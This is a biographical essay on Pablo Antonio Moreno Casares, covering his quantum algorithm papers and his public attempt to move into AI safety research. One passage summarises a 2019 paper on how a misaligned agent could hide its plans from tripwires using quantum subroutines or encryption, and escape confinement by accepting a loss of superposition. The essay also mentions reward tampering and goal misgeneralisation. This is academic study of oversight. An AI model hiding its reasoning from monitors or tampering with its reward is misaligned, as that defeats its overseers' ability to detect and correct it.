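# Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares: quantum algorithms research and work on AI safety

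## Physics training and doctoral research in Madrid, 2017 to 2022

Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares is a Spanish physicist who designs algorithms for quantum computers, which manipulate quantum states instead of ordinary bits. They earned a doctorate at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid and joined Xanadu, a quantum computing company, in September 2022. They publish papers as Pablo A. M. Casares and write on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum as PabloAMC.

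For several years, Moreno Casares also tried to move into AI safety, which is research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue what people intend. Much of the field's early support came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money or a career. On their personal website, Moreno Casares writes that they aim to do the most good with their career, and names the development of AI as one area where they expect large opportunities. Their case is worth following because they documented the attempt publicly while its outcome was still open. Their physics training is relevant because their eventual choice depended partly on whether someone trained in quantum algorithms already had something to offer AI safety. In both 2019 and 2022, Moreno Casares thought that such a person mostly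 did not.

Moreno Casares earned a BSc in physics from the University of Extremadura in 2017 and an MSc in mathematical and theoretical physics from Oxford in 2018. They began a doctorate in Madrid that September under Miguel Ángel Martín-Delgado, whose work includes a major family of quantum error-correcting codes. The thesis, *Fault-tolerant quantum algorithms*, is dated January 2023 on its title page, but Moreno Casares signed the declaration of originality on 1 September 2022. Moreno Casares (2023) explains that they chose to study algorithms for error-corrected machines that might come later because an error-prone quantum machine that manages a thousand operations is unlikely to outperform an ordinary computer that handles billions.

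### Qubits, walks and error correction

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum unit of memory, has a state with two components, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ such components, about a quadrillion, and a single operation can act on all of them. But a measurement returns only one string of 0s and 1s and destroys the rest, so the results can't all be read out. A quantum algorithm therefore has to shrink the components for wrong answers and increase those for right answers before the measurement.

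Grover's algorithm, the standard example, finds one marked item in an unordered list of N. An ordinary computer has to check the items one by one. Grover's algorithm starts with all N in equal superposition, then repeatedly flips the sign of the marked item's component and reflects every component about their average. Each round turns the state by a small fixed angle towards the marked item, reaching it after about (π/4)√N rounds. Physicists call this a quadratic speedup because the number of steps grows as √N instead of N. A proof that predates Grover's discovery shows that no quantum algorithm can beat √N for a search with no structure to exploit.

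Quantum walks extend the idea to searches that have some structure. An ordinary random walk moves between candidate solutions with fixed probabilities, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly as 1/δ, where δ measures how quickly its position stops depending on where it started. A quantum walk moves through many candidates in superposition and can often find its target in about 1/√δ steps.

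All these counts assume error-free qubits. Real qubits pick up errors constantly, so engineers plan to build each logical qubit, a reliable unit of memory, out of many error-prone physical ones. This takes extra time as well as hardware. Some operations on logical qubits still need fairly little of either, but T and Toffoli gates need more, because the usual way of performing them uses up special quantum states that the machine must first purify. The number of T or Toffoli gates therefore gives a rough idea of how long an algorithm would take.

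### QFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function in the body depends on the shape it folds into. Two angles per amino acid largely determine that shape. The natural fold is usually the one with the lowest energy, so predicting it means searching over combinations of angles, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the chain. Most earlier quantum proposals simplified the problem by placing the protein on a lattice. *QFold* (Casares, Campos and Martin-Delgado, 2021) works with the angles instead. It was published in the journal *Quantum Science and Technology* the following year.

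A neural network called Minifold, a small imitation of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, first guesses the angles from the amino acid sequence. The Metropolis algorithm, an old and widely used search method, then refines them. In its ordinary form, the algorithm changes an angle at random and keeps the change if the energy falls. If the energy rises from Eᵢ to Eⱼ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−β(Eⱼ − Eᵢ)). A smaller β makes it accept such increases more often, so the search can leave a poor local minimum instead of staying near the bottom of it.

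The quantum version does the same in superposition. At each step the computer

1. puts all possible moves into superposition;
2. rotates an extra qubit, the "coin", so that its component for 1 matches the probability of accepting the move;
3. changes the angle in those branches where the coin is 1;
4. undoes the preparation of coin and move, and applies a reflection like the one in Grover's algorithm.

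After a chosen number of steps, the angles are measured, and the procedure starts over if the answer is wrong. To compare the quantum and ordinary versions fairly, the team computed the expected number of steps including restarts, t · log(0.1) / log(1 − p(t)), where p(t) is the chance of a right answer after t steps and 0.1 is the accepted chance of failure. For each molecule, they used the t that minimized this number.

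No quantum computer could run QFold at a useful size, so the team simulated one on ordinary hardware. This limited them to tiny protein fragments: ten molecules with two amino acids, ten with three, and four with four. Each angle could take only a few values, so the search spaces contained between 64 and 1,024 combinations. The team also computed every energy in advance and stored the results in a lookup table for the quantum walk to use, which works for a test but is impossible for a real protein.

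They then fitted a power law in which the quantum time grows as the ordinary time to the power e, so an e of 1 means no gain and an e of 0.5 means a quadratic speedup. The exponent was 0.89 starting from Minifold's guess and 0.53 starting from random angles. Casares and colleagues distrust the second figure because, in the smallest cases, the best quantum strategy was to take two steps and start again, which is close to guessing at random. This made the quantum walk look bad on small problems and so flattened the fitted line. With the Minifold start, changing β during the run gave exponents between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the schedule, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.18. For some schedules, the data are therefore compatible with no advantage.

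For molecules of four amino acids, the neural network's guess cut the expected quantum search from about 150 steps to 26, but for two amino acids it was no better than chance. A trial on an IBM quantum processor, using four qubits and two steps of the walk, raised the probability of the correct fold in seven of eight molecules. The probability fell in the eighth, and the team suspected a hardware fault but could not confirm it.

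Extrapolating from the exponent of 0.89 to a protein of 250 amino acids, Casares and colleagues estimated that the quantum walk would need at least 10⁸⁷ times fewer steps than its classical counterpart. They also compared the time for a single 64-bit multiplication on quantum and classical computers, and found that error correction would make each quantum step about 10¹¹ times slower. Because the reduction in steps far exceeds this slowdown, they judged that the method would be competitive on a mature quantum computer, though not on the early error-corrected ones.

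By the same formula, the ordinary algorithm needs about 10⁷⁹⁵ steps and the quantum one about 10⁷⁰⁷, so neither will ever finish. With an exponent of 0.89 and a slowdown of 11 orders of magnitude, the quantum machine is faster only on problems that would take an ordinary computer more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The extrapolation also rests on only three sizes of search space. Moreno Casares drew a harsher conclusion in the thesis, calling the main lesson of the simulations "rather a negative result" because an advantage of this size is very unlikely to be useful once the overhead of error correction is included. By then AlphaFold, running on ordinary hardware, often matched the precision of expensive laboratory methods.

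### TFermion

Chemistry looked more promising because the system being studied is itself quantum. The central tool is quantum phase estimation, an algorithm that reads out the energy of a molecule or material from its quantum state. A state of definite energy changes over time only in its phase, which turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to the energy. The computer simulates the molecule for a series of durations, each twice the last, and a routine called the quantum Fourier transform converts the phase into digits. Halving the error in the energy roughly doubles the computation required.

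There are many methods for carrying out the simulation, and for the older ones the literature often gave only the rate at which the required computing resources grow, not the amount needed. *TFermion* (Casares, Campos and Martin-Delgado, 2021) presented a software library that calculates the number of T gates required. The user chooses a molecule and a method. The library then works out the molecule's parameters, divides the permitted error among its sources to keep the number of T gates low, and returns that number. The total error must stay under 0.0016 hartree, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry.

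Of the methods Casares and colleagues tested, the one that needed the fewest T gates for a single water molecule used 6.0 × 10¹¹. A method called qDRIFT, which applies randomly chosen pieces of the simulation, needed 1.4 × 10¹⁹, over twenty million times as many. Ordinary computers handle water well, so these figures are useful only for comparing methods. A more serious target is FeMoco, the metal core of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The lowest count for one standard description of FeMoco was 2.4 × 10¹³ T gates. They checked this result against an earlier published estimate of 4.8 × 10¹², which had left out the chance of failure. When they left it out too, they got 4.6 × 10¹².

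The library doesn't count qubits or the resources needed to prepare the molecule's starting state. The second omission matters more because phase estimation will usually return an energy other than the lowest if the starting state only slightly resembles the lowest-energy state. In his thesis, Moreno Casares treats this preparation as the main bottleneck in quantum chemistry. Still, TFermion, which appeared in the journal *Quantum* in 2022, led to the collaboration with Xanadu, which began with battery materials.

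The publication list of the Universidad Complutense de Madrid also includes two papers from 2020, on a quantum algorithm for linear programming and on one for sampling against adversarial attacks in machine learning, and two from 2023 that apply the quantum Metropolis method to optimisation problems and to gravitational waves. Both 2020 papers built on techniques that had promised exponential speedups, but Moreno Casares explains in his thesis why the algorithms offer only polynomial ones. The linear programming algorithm must be repeated many times to read out its entire solution. The machine learning algorithm lost its exponential advantage because Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, discovered that ordinary computers can imitate many such algorithms with clever random sampling.

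### Would quantum computing matter for AI safety?

Moreno Casares had taken up this question early in the doctorate with Jaime Sevilla, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether people working on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what people intend, need to understand quantum computers. They summarized the technology in three rules of thumb. Quantum computers are faster, usually quadratically and sometimes exponentially. Nobody can efficiently read their internal state while they run. They cannot interact with the outside world without losing at least part of their superposition.

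Their main argument was that the worst problems in alignment research still lacked a precise formulation, and quantum computing had only ever helped to solve problems that somebody had already formulated. It acts as a black-box accelerator, so it might one day make a safe algorithm fast enough to use, but it would not help define one. They also warned that some crude and opaque methods of building AI, previously too slow, could become practical with the extra speed.

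They then divided alignment strategies into two kinds. Incentive design means building an agent so that it has reason to pursue good goals. The hardware hardly matters for this strategy, because a design that is safe only as long as the agent never gets exponentially more computing power is not safe anyway. Active oversight means watching an agent and intervening when something looks wrong, so an unreadable internal state could be an obstacle. Sevilla and Moreno found four places where this unreadability, or some other quantum effect, might matter.

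*Tripwires* are mechanisms that detect or block an agent's attempts to tamper with its own reward. A tripwire that inspects the agent's internal state would fail on quantum subroutines, because an overseer can efficiently read only their inputs and outputs. A misaligned agent could also hide its plans with ordinary encryption, but encryption with no evident purpose looks suspicious, whereas a superposition has an innocent explanation. Sevilla and Moreno sketched a possible remedy in which a flag qubit inside the computation freezes any branch where the tripwire has gone off.

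*Adversarial blinding* keeps an agent from working out how its rewards are generated. An overseer with a quantum computer could generate rewards from a probability distribution that an agent without one cannot efficiently compute.

*Informed oversight* requires a verifier that can keep up with an increasingly powerful agent. A quantum verifier might quickly check what would take the agent exponential time to check. But this would require keeping the agent away from quantum hardware, and it is unclear whether anyone could.

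*Side effects*, where an agent acts outside its bounds, are hard to detect reliably by looking for the disturbance that contact with the world causes in a quantum state. Looking also disturbs the state, and part of a state can appear classical for harmless reasons. Quantum hardware doesn't confine an agent either, since the agent can get out by accepting the partial loss of its superposition.

Blinding and informed oversight both assume that the overseer has a quantum computer the agent cannot reach, which is an odd assumption to make about an agent powerful enough to worry about. Sevilla and Moreno listed it among their open questions and described the whole paper as exploratory. They concluded that quantum computing was unlikely to help with the bottlenecks in alignment at the time, partly because most alignment work was then incentive design. That reason has weakened, since much safety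 research now consists of monitoring systems and inspecting their internals. The tripwire problem would therefore matter more today, but only if advanced AI ran on quantum computers.

By 2022 Moreno Casares was 95% sure that advanced AI will not use quantum computing. They gave this estimate in the comments under *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, an EA Forum post in which they considered leaving the field. They reasoned that error correction and other hardware requirements slow quantum computers by about 10 orders of magnitude, and that a quadratic speedup will not make up for this on generic problems. QFold had run into the same problem.

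Suppose an ordinary computer needs N steps, a quantum computer needs √N, and each quantum step takes 10¹⁰ times as long. The quantum computer is faster only if 10¹⁰ × √N is less than N, which means N must exceed 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁰ steps would take a single ordinary processor about 3,200 years. A million processors sharing the work would finish in a little over a day, so the break-even point is even higher for problems that can be split into parts. Because the break-even point is the square of the slowdown, the argument is sensitive to progress in hardware. If the slowdown fell to 10⁶, the break-even point would drop to 10¹² steps, an everyday computation. The argument does not apply to exponential speedups. Moreno Casares judged separately that these arise mainly in simulating quantum systems such as molecules and materials, which is useful but "different from AI".

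Some commenters thought Moreno Casares was throwing away an advantage. One argued that most impact comes from people of extreme ability, and that a leading quantum company wanted to hire them while no leading AI safety organisation had sought them out. They were also the only person with a quantum computing doctorate the commenter had met in effective altruism, so the commenter thought they should spend serious time on how the skill might fit. Moreno Casares replied that one to three hours a month would be enough to keep watch, and that with their background they could quickly learn whatever came up. If the 95% is about right, that seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on the other 5%.

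Another commenter asked what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer, even if quantum computers play no part in building it. Moreno Casares replied that it would be "very capable of chemistry", and added that quantum neural networks did not look likely to learn ordinary data more efficiently than conventional ones. Moreno Casares also said that AlphaFold works so well because proteins behave almost classically, and cited QFold as published evidence that a quantum version would probably not do better.

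The chemistry answer does not resolve one of the open questions from 2019, which was whether quantum computers might speed up AI indirectly, by improving materials science and so leading to better *ordinary* computers. The break-even calculation does not apply to that route, and the 2022 replies did not address it.

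## The attempt to move into AI safety, 2018 to 2023

### Through effective altruism

Moreno Casares came to effective altruism through an interest in ending poverty. In early 2018, halfway through the master's at Oxford, they went to a talk by Catherine Hollander of GiveWell, an organisation that works out which charities do the most good with a donation. On the EA Forum, PabloAMC mostly credits the people they met for what followed. Darius Meissner, whom they met at the talk, invited them to dinner and took the time to understand them. One simple conversation about eating animals led them to start buying less meat.

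Longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a key priority, appealed to Moreno Casares less. The Oxford group was giving it a lot of attention that year, but Moreno Casares found the arguments about the "astronomical" importance of the future fuzzy and could not see what to do about it. The group was arguing for a change of career, which was a less definite step than giving money or becoming vegetarian. At a later careers retreat, talk of paperclips (the stock example of a powerful AI that pursues a trivial goal and harms everyone in the process) put Moreno Casares off further. Longtermism played only a small part in their choice of doctorate.

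Back in Madrid, Moreno Casares found a new EA group at an introductory event, liked Pablo Melchor's welcome, and helped to run events until the pandemic. Jaime Sevilla, their co-author on the 2019 quantum computing paper, pressed them to get on with organising. They did not come to accept longtermism as the movement's defining belief. In a later comment they said they would prefer EA to stand for doing "the most good", and noted that preventing global catastrophes is reason enough to work on AI safety.

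By September 2021, Moreno Casares had spent about three years trying to learn AI safety. In *A tough career decision*, PabloAMC (2022) recounts taking part in two AI Safety Camps, where newcomers try out research in small teams, and leading discussions on introductory courses. They also spent the summer of 2021 interning with José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who studies how to measure intelligence.

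They wanted an academic post. In September 2020, in *Estimation of probabilities to get tenure track in academia*, they had estimated that a doctoral student who wants a permanent job has a 15 to 30% chance of getting one. The number of first-author papers mattered most, and their first publications were only just appearing after two years of the doctorate.

### A causal model of what people want

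In November 2021 Moreno Casares applied for a postdoctoral grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They went to a conference that autumn mainly to get comments on the proposal, and in *Reflections on EA Global London* they thank the researchers and fund managers who gave them half an hour each. A few months later they also applied to Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder. Both applications were for work in Chicago with Victor Veitch, who applies causal methods to machine learning.

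The proposals started from value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want and then acts on it. Moreno Casares thought that inferring preferences was complex, and that a system may learn something that merely correlates with what people want, then keep pursuing it after the correlation breaks down. The proposed remedy was causal representation learning, which means learning high-level variables and the causal relations between them from raw data. Nobody can observe a preference directly, and it can act as a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes one look like the cause of the other.

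For example, suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of two types of user. Type A users tend to ask for detail, so 90% of the answers they get are long, and they like 80% of answers whatever the length. Only 10% of the answers type B users get are long, and they like 40% of answers whatever the length. Nine in ten long answers go to type A, so users like 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of them. For short answers the proportions reverse, and users like 44%. Length doesn't affect whether anyone likes an answer, but a system that learned from these ratings would learn to treat long answers as better and start padding its own.

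The designers need to know how many answers users would like if the system made all of them long. Causal inference writes this with a "do", to mark something that somebody sets instead of merely observing it:

P(like | do(long)) = P(like | long, A) · P(A) + P(like | long, B) · P(B) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

Short answers also score 0.6, so padding an answer does not raise its score. But the formula needs the user's type, which the ratings do not record. Length and likes alone cannot distinguish these users from a single group that really prefers long answers. If each user rates many answers, the system can compare that user's ratings of long and short ones. It can also choose lengths at random, which breaks the link between type and length. The FLI application therefore included the question of how to choose the most informative interventions.

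It also drew on transportability, the theory of when a causal finding carries over to a new setting. Suppose the chatbot moves to a country where 20% of users are type A. If each type reacts as before, the designers can predict 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 48% without a new experiment.

Much of the FLI application concerned causal incentives. Researchers in this area draw a diagram of an agent's decisions, its goals and the things that influence them, and use it to work out what the agent has reason to change. They want to rule out, for example, an agent that gains by tampering with its reward or by making the person who gives it feedback more predictable. The method takes the diagram as given, but Moreno Casares hoped to learn it from behaviour or language. He expected the learned diagram to be difficult to interpret. If a person's preferences were spread over several variables, it would be hard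 to make sure that the agent had no incentive to influence any of them.

The Open Philanthropy version put preferences first and proposed four projects:

- Repeat a 2017 experiment in which AI systems learned Atari games from people's choices between short clips, this time with a causal model of the preferences, and then alter the games to see how well the system adapts.
- Find interactive ways to separate features that occur together in human data.
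- Learn causal models from language as well as behaviour and match the two, so that a system could explain in plain words why a video game player made a move. Moreno Casares expected this to be the hardest.
- Train agents whose incentives do not lead them to tamper with feedback.

They estimated at least a 25% chance that these techniques would become an important part of future general AI systems, but they were very uncertain. Causal methods needed a lot of computation and did worse than ordinary ones on most standard tasks, so they imagined a system using them only when it encountered something new.

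Ilya Shpitser, who researches causal inference, objected on LessWrong that "causal representation learning" was too vague a label and that people in causal machine learning kept reinventing older work, often badly. Shpitser also thought that many problems only look causal. On this view, a problem is causal when there is a gap between the distribution somebody has data on and a larger one they want to know about. In the chatbot example, the data cover the answers users happened to see, and the designers want to know about any answer the system might give. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, is not causal by this test because it has no confounding.

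Moreno Casares largely accepted the first two points. On the third, they replied that value learning might well qualify, because preferences are hidden and can confound, and compared it to a 2020 paper by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim on imitation learning with unobserved confounders. Moreno Casares conceded more on their suggestion that a causal view would help when AI changes things in ways nobody foresaw. Shpitser answered that data science cannot predict things for which there is no data. Moreno Casares agreed, and said they had meant transportability. This was a retreat from the proposal's promise of robustness to whatever changes AI itself would bring, because transport works only where somebody can say what has changed and what has stayed the same.

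Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, was not sure which sub-problem the proposal meant to address. Moreno Casares had written that they knew of nobody using these techniques in AI safety. Holtman pointed them to two recent workshops and to Holtman's own speculation that counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise, may help to define human values. In most of that work, researchers built the causal reasoning by hand, though Holtman thought a learning system might construct it. Moreno Casares replied with a list of the literature they knew best. In *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, they reported that by March 2022 most of the negative feedback was that the proposal was still too high-level. They thought it more likely that they were the wrong person for the project than that the project was useless.

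### Why money did not buy experts

Vagueness was also Moreno Casares's main complaint about the field as a whole. That month, they argued in *The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022) that AI safety should become a respected academic subject. Its early community distrusted universities and grew up around independent institutes and researchers. Moreno Casares granted that academia is bureaucratic, slow and too centred on ego, but argued that writing papers forces people to solve concrete problems and brings them feedback. They added that the rest of the world relies on academia to tell knowledge "from quackery".

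Many people called the field preparadigmatic, meaning it lacked agreed problems and methods. Moreno Casares wanted to change this by defining smaller problems, toy ones if necessary, that an experienced professor could start working on. Moreno Casares also wanted less talk of human extinction, which had at first seemed to them like an attempt to win the argument by citing a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Chris Leong worried that academics who never heard about extinction might end up solving a different problem.

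They gave similar advice to people starting out. In a LessWrong comment, they wrote that independent research is financially insecure and that good work takes longer without supervision. They suggested finding a good supervisor outside AI safety whose tools looked useful. Veitch fitted this description fairly well, but had agreed to take them on only if they could work more or less independently.

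In *Meditations*, Moreno Casares asked the EA Forum why AI safety, if it had so much money, could not simply hire the world's best AI researchers, and listed the answers they had already heard. Moreno Casares liked the answer that experts want problems concrete enough to play with, and knew of well-known researchers in another field who stayed away from AI safety because they found progress hard to measure. Ryan Carey, who works on causal incentives and had commented on both proposals, thought that senior researchers are less likely to change fields.

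One commenter replied that experts in machine learning are not experts in AI safety. The commenter added that even a sincere one might need a year or more to get a sense of such vague problems, and that prestige or personal conviction might motivate them more than money. Another commenter cited three pioneers of deep learning whom companies had presumably tried to hire full-time. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton then held university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and Yoshua Bengio had stayed entirely in academia. If conviction keeps such researchers where they are, a well-posed toy problem will not persuade them to change fields either.

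Moreno Casares had received a more useful answer in September 2021, when they asked *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI Safety*. A commenter wrote that academics take up work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable, and that importance and interest were the smallest obstacles. The problem, in the commenter's view, was that few people could judge the quality of AI safety work. Reviewers elsewhere in machine learning could check whether a method beat the best score on a benchmark, but an AI safety paper needed a trusted expert to think hard about it. The commenter thought concrete problems would help only if they came with a way to measure success.

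The main dispute in the comments on *The role of academia* was whether anyone could produce such problems. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agreed that a paradigm would be great but wrote that "you can't just wish that into existence". Lukas Gloor suspected that anyone who could simplify the problem usefully might already have solved the hardest part. Sevilla was more hopeful, and thought that the safety community should create an equivalent of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and leave academics to build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win set off the deep learning boom.

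Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in working out what happens inside neural networks. Sevilla answered that two of the most important methods for explaining a model's outputs had come from universities. Simon Skade objected that academic incentives reward small results on current systems, whereas AI safety needed breakthroughs, and that human-level AI would probably be quite different from those systems. Moreno Casares replied that deep learning was the only visible path to such AI, and that breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail. The strongest systems still come from deep learning, so Moreno Casares has been right on that point so far.

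They ended by agreeing with Byrnes that each project should go wherever it fits best, whether that is a university, a company, a nonprofit or independent work. According to a later Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the tech industry now develops most of the important components of the leading language models, which supports Byrnes's doubts about academia. But a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023 told the publication that staying insulated from commercial pressure there is probably harder now, which is an argument for universities that Moreno Casares did not make in 2022.

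### The choice of Xanadu

By April 2022, Moreno Casares had a few months left in their doctorate. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, had agreed to fund their move into AI safety. FLI had turned them down, and Moreno Casares felt they had failed to explain in the interview why a causal perspective would be useful. Open Philanthropy was behind schedule and had not answered. On the quantum side, IBM, Google and Amazon never replied, but the startups Zapata, PsiQuantum and Xanadu made offers.

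On 9 April PabloAMC announced that they had "(reluctantly)" decided on Xanadu. They had already worked with the company and felt valued there. They could work remotely, keep publishing, and learn machine learning and software engineering without having to change fields. They also had personal reasons. They allowed a day or so for anyone to persuade them otherwise.

One commenter expected AI safety to keep growing, which would make switching later easier. Another had spent three years at Google before moving to work with a more direct benefit, and thought the time there had been good preparation. Under *Meditations*, two commenters had judged that the safety job would do more direct good, but had also told Moreno Casares to weigh personal happiness.

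Open Philanthropy later approved its grant as well, so two of the three funders had backed the plan, and Moreno Casares postponed the postdoc. This fits the commenters' view that AI safety was short of things other than money, though one case proves little.

### Weekend posts and the 2023 proposal

Moreno Casares planned to keep studying the subject by spending one day each weekend writing posts that explained papers on causality and AI safety. In *How to write a LW sequence to learn a topic*, they called this a "lesser alternative" to the postdoc, with the same aim of learning enough to do original research later. Juan Garcia, a commenter on the April decision, liked the plan but advised them to make themselves accountable to someone so that they would keep to it.

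The plan allowed too little time. In March they had estimated that they would need a couple of years in the field before they could pose good questions, and two years of five-day weeks would take ten years at one day a week.

Moreno Casares seems to have written only one more post of this kind. The EA Forum posts listed under PabloAMC, which run to December 2024, include none on causality after the decision. On LessWrong they published *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified*, a summary of a paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt about agents whose actions a human can override. The paper showed that researchers can sometimes predict an agent's behaviour from its training algorithm alone, which weakened the case for Moreno Casares's own proposal. People had often told them that causal incentive research has a basic limitation, because real agents have no causal diagram in their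 minds to analyse, and this was the main reason they had put causal representation learning at the centre of their agenda.

They still returned to the idea in January 2023, in an entry for a contest on goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, because the same behaviour served both goals in training. In a standard example, an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent often ignores it and runs to the end.

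Moreno Casares acknowledged that a causal model cannot separate "get the coin" from "reach the end" either if the two always coincide. They hoped that the agent could ask for human demonstrations in settings designed to make the two goals differ, and then adapt from a small amount of new data. They also narrowed the plan, so that causal models would represent only human preferences and ordinary deep learning would handle the rest. They would begin with gridworlds, very simple games on a grid in which the system can observe everything except what the person wants, and where it would quickly become clear if an idea failed. This plan came much closer to naming a sub-problem, as Holtman had asked.

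The entry also listed reasons for doubt. A system that has learned what people want will not necessarily pursue it, and the technique might do more to make AI capable than to make it safe. Finding causal relations is hard even when somebody supplies the variables, and the system would have to find those as well. Moreno Casares, who had been at Xanadu for four months, described the agenda as something they aimed to pursue at some point.

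## Quantum chemistry at Xanadu, from 2022

Xanadu is a Toronto company that builds light-based quantum computers and maintains PennyLane, a software library for programming quantum computers. Moreno Casares says that one of their doctoral papers led the company to get in touch, and that the collaboration began before they joined Xanadu. In *Simulating key properties of lithium-ion batteries with a fault-tolerant quantum computer*, Delgado, Casares and colleagues (2022) used TFermion to estimate the computing resources such a simulation would need. Moreno Casares was joint first author and still at the Universidad Complutense at the time.

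Moreno Casares lists the job on their website as running from September 2022 to the present. Their undated profile on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, also lists them at Xanadu. Neither page is recent enough to show whether they still work there in December 2026.

### Battery materials

The 2022 paper, written with Volkswagen, is about the cathode, the electrode that takes in lithium ions as a battery discharges. The cathode is the main limit on a battery's performance and can account for half its cost. Delgado and colleagues showed how to calculate three of the cathode's properties from ground-state energies, the lowest energies its electrons can have.

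The first is voltage, which comes from comparing the cathode before and after it takes in lithium. For dilithium iron silicate, their test material, the formula is

V = −[E(Li₂FeSiO₄) − E(LiFeSiO₄) − E(Li)] / F

where the constant F converts the energy difference into volts. Ionic mobility, which affects how fast a battery can charge, depends on the energy barrier an ion must cross to hop to the next vacant site. The hopping rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so at room temperature an error of 0.06 electronvolts changes the answer about tenfold. Thermal stability matters because a charged cathode can break down and release oxygen, which may set the battery alight. The temperature at which this begins is roughly the energy needed to release the oxygen divided by the entropy of the gas.

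These energies are hard to calculate accurately enough on ordinary computers. The repeating unit of this crystal contains 156 electrons, and their exact quantum state is a function of 468 coordinates, which is far too large to store. Chemists mostly use density functional theory (DFT) instead, which works with the density of electrons at each point in space, a function of only three coordinates. But one term in the DFT energy is known only approximately. The resulting errors largely cancel when chemists subtract the energies of two similar materials. In a battery, however, an electron moves from metallic lithium, where it is spread out, to a metal oxide, where it stays close to one atom. The errors then don't cancel, and the predicted voltage can be wrong by as much as a volt. For dilithium iron silicate, standard DFT predictions are 0.4 to 0.7 volts below the measured 3.1 volts. A common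 correction cuts the error to 0.24 volts, but it is less useful for designing new materials because it contains a parameter that chemists have to set separately for each material, usually from experimental data.

A quantum computer can hold the full state, because the number of qubits it needs grows only in proportion to the number of electrons. Delgado and colleagues gave each electron a register of about log₂ N qubits, which records which of N plane waves (regular ripples that fill the crystal) the electron occupies. A larger N gives a finer description and takes few extra qubits, but more gates. They estimated that one run of quantum phase estimation would need 2,375 to 6,652 logical qubits, depending on N, and trillions of gates. With a reasonable N, a run would take a few weeks at an optimistic clock rate of 100 megahertz, but at 10 kilohertz it would take years even with the smallest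 N.

Much of this effort goes into an atom's inner electrons, which take no part in bonding and hardly affect the answer. Wave functions oscillate so quickly near the nucleus that describing them requires an enormous number of plane waves. A pseudopotential replaces the nucleus and the inner electrons with a single smoother attraction, chosen so that the outer electrons keep the same energies. Pseudopotentials are routine in DFT. Shokrian Zini, Delgado and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum simulation of battery materials using ionic pseudopotentials*, built what they believe is the first quantum algorithm to use one. Moreno Casares, by then at Xanadu, was the fourth author. A pseudopotential is mathematically more complicated than ordinary electrical attraction, so each step of the simulation could need enough extra computation to cancel the benefit. The team avoided much of the extra arithmetic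 by having the quantum computer look up precomputed values.

They applied the method to three lithium-excess cathodes, in which additional lithium replaces some of the metal. These could store up to twice as much charge as conventional cathodes, but they lose much of that capacity after a single charge, and researchers disagree about why. For lithium manganese oxide, the pseudopotential cut the number of electrons from 808 to 408 and the number of plane waves from 580 million to about 55,000. This lowered the estimated requirements from 24,974 logical qubits and 2.16 × 10¹⁹ Toffoli gates to 9,808 qubits and 5.00 × 10¹⁵ gates. The other two materials needed 11,130 logical qubits with 4.84 × 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates, and 10,260 with 3.87 × 10¹⁵. Shokrian Zini and colleagues describe the reduction in Toffoli gates as about four orders of magnitude, though their figures show a reduction of between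 3,000 and 7,600 times.

They also recalculated the number of Toffoli gates needed for dilithium iron silicate, getting 1.59 × 10¹⁷ without the pseudopotential and 6.38 × 10¹³ with it. The first figure is far above the trillions estimated in 2022, partly because a convergence test indicated that about 55 million plane waves were needed, not the million considered sufficient in the earlier paper.

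At a million Toffoli gates a second, one after another, a computation with 5 × 10¹⁵ of them would take nearly 160 years. The accuracy may also be insufficient to distinguish competing phases of these materials, which typically differ by about 1 thousandth of an electronvolt. The estimates allow an error of about 43 thousandths for a block of 72 atoms, or nearly 3 thousandths for each of its 16 formula units, so telling such phases apart would probably take a few times more computation.

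### GradDFT

Another approach is to improve DFT itself, which is the purpose of the software library GradDFT. Casares, Baker and colleagues introduced the library in *Grad DFT* (2023), which Moreno Casares calls their "coolest article". The paper appeared in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* in 2024 with Moreno Casares as first author.

DFT rests on a theorem that the electron density alone determines the ground-state energy. In practice, chemists add up five terms:

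E = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion within the electron cloud + repulsion between the nuclei + E_xc

They can calculate the first four. The last, the exchange-correlation energy E_xc, corrects for treating the electrons as a smooth cloud of charge that doesn't interact in any other way. Real electrons avoid one another, and those with the same spin do so even without electrical repulsion. E_xc is a functional, a rule that takes the entire density and returns one number. An exact rule exists, but results in complexity theory suggest that computing it for every system would take exponential effort. Chemists therefore rely on many approximations.

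GradDFT lets a neural network mix these approximations, with different proportions at different points in space:

E_xc = ∫ [c₁(r) e₁(r) + c₂(r) e₂(r) + …] dr

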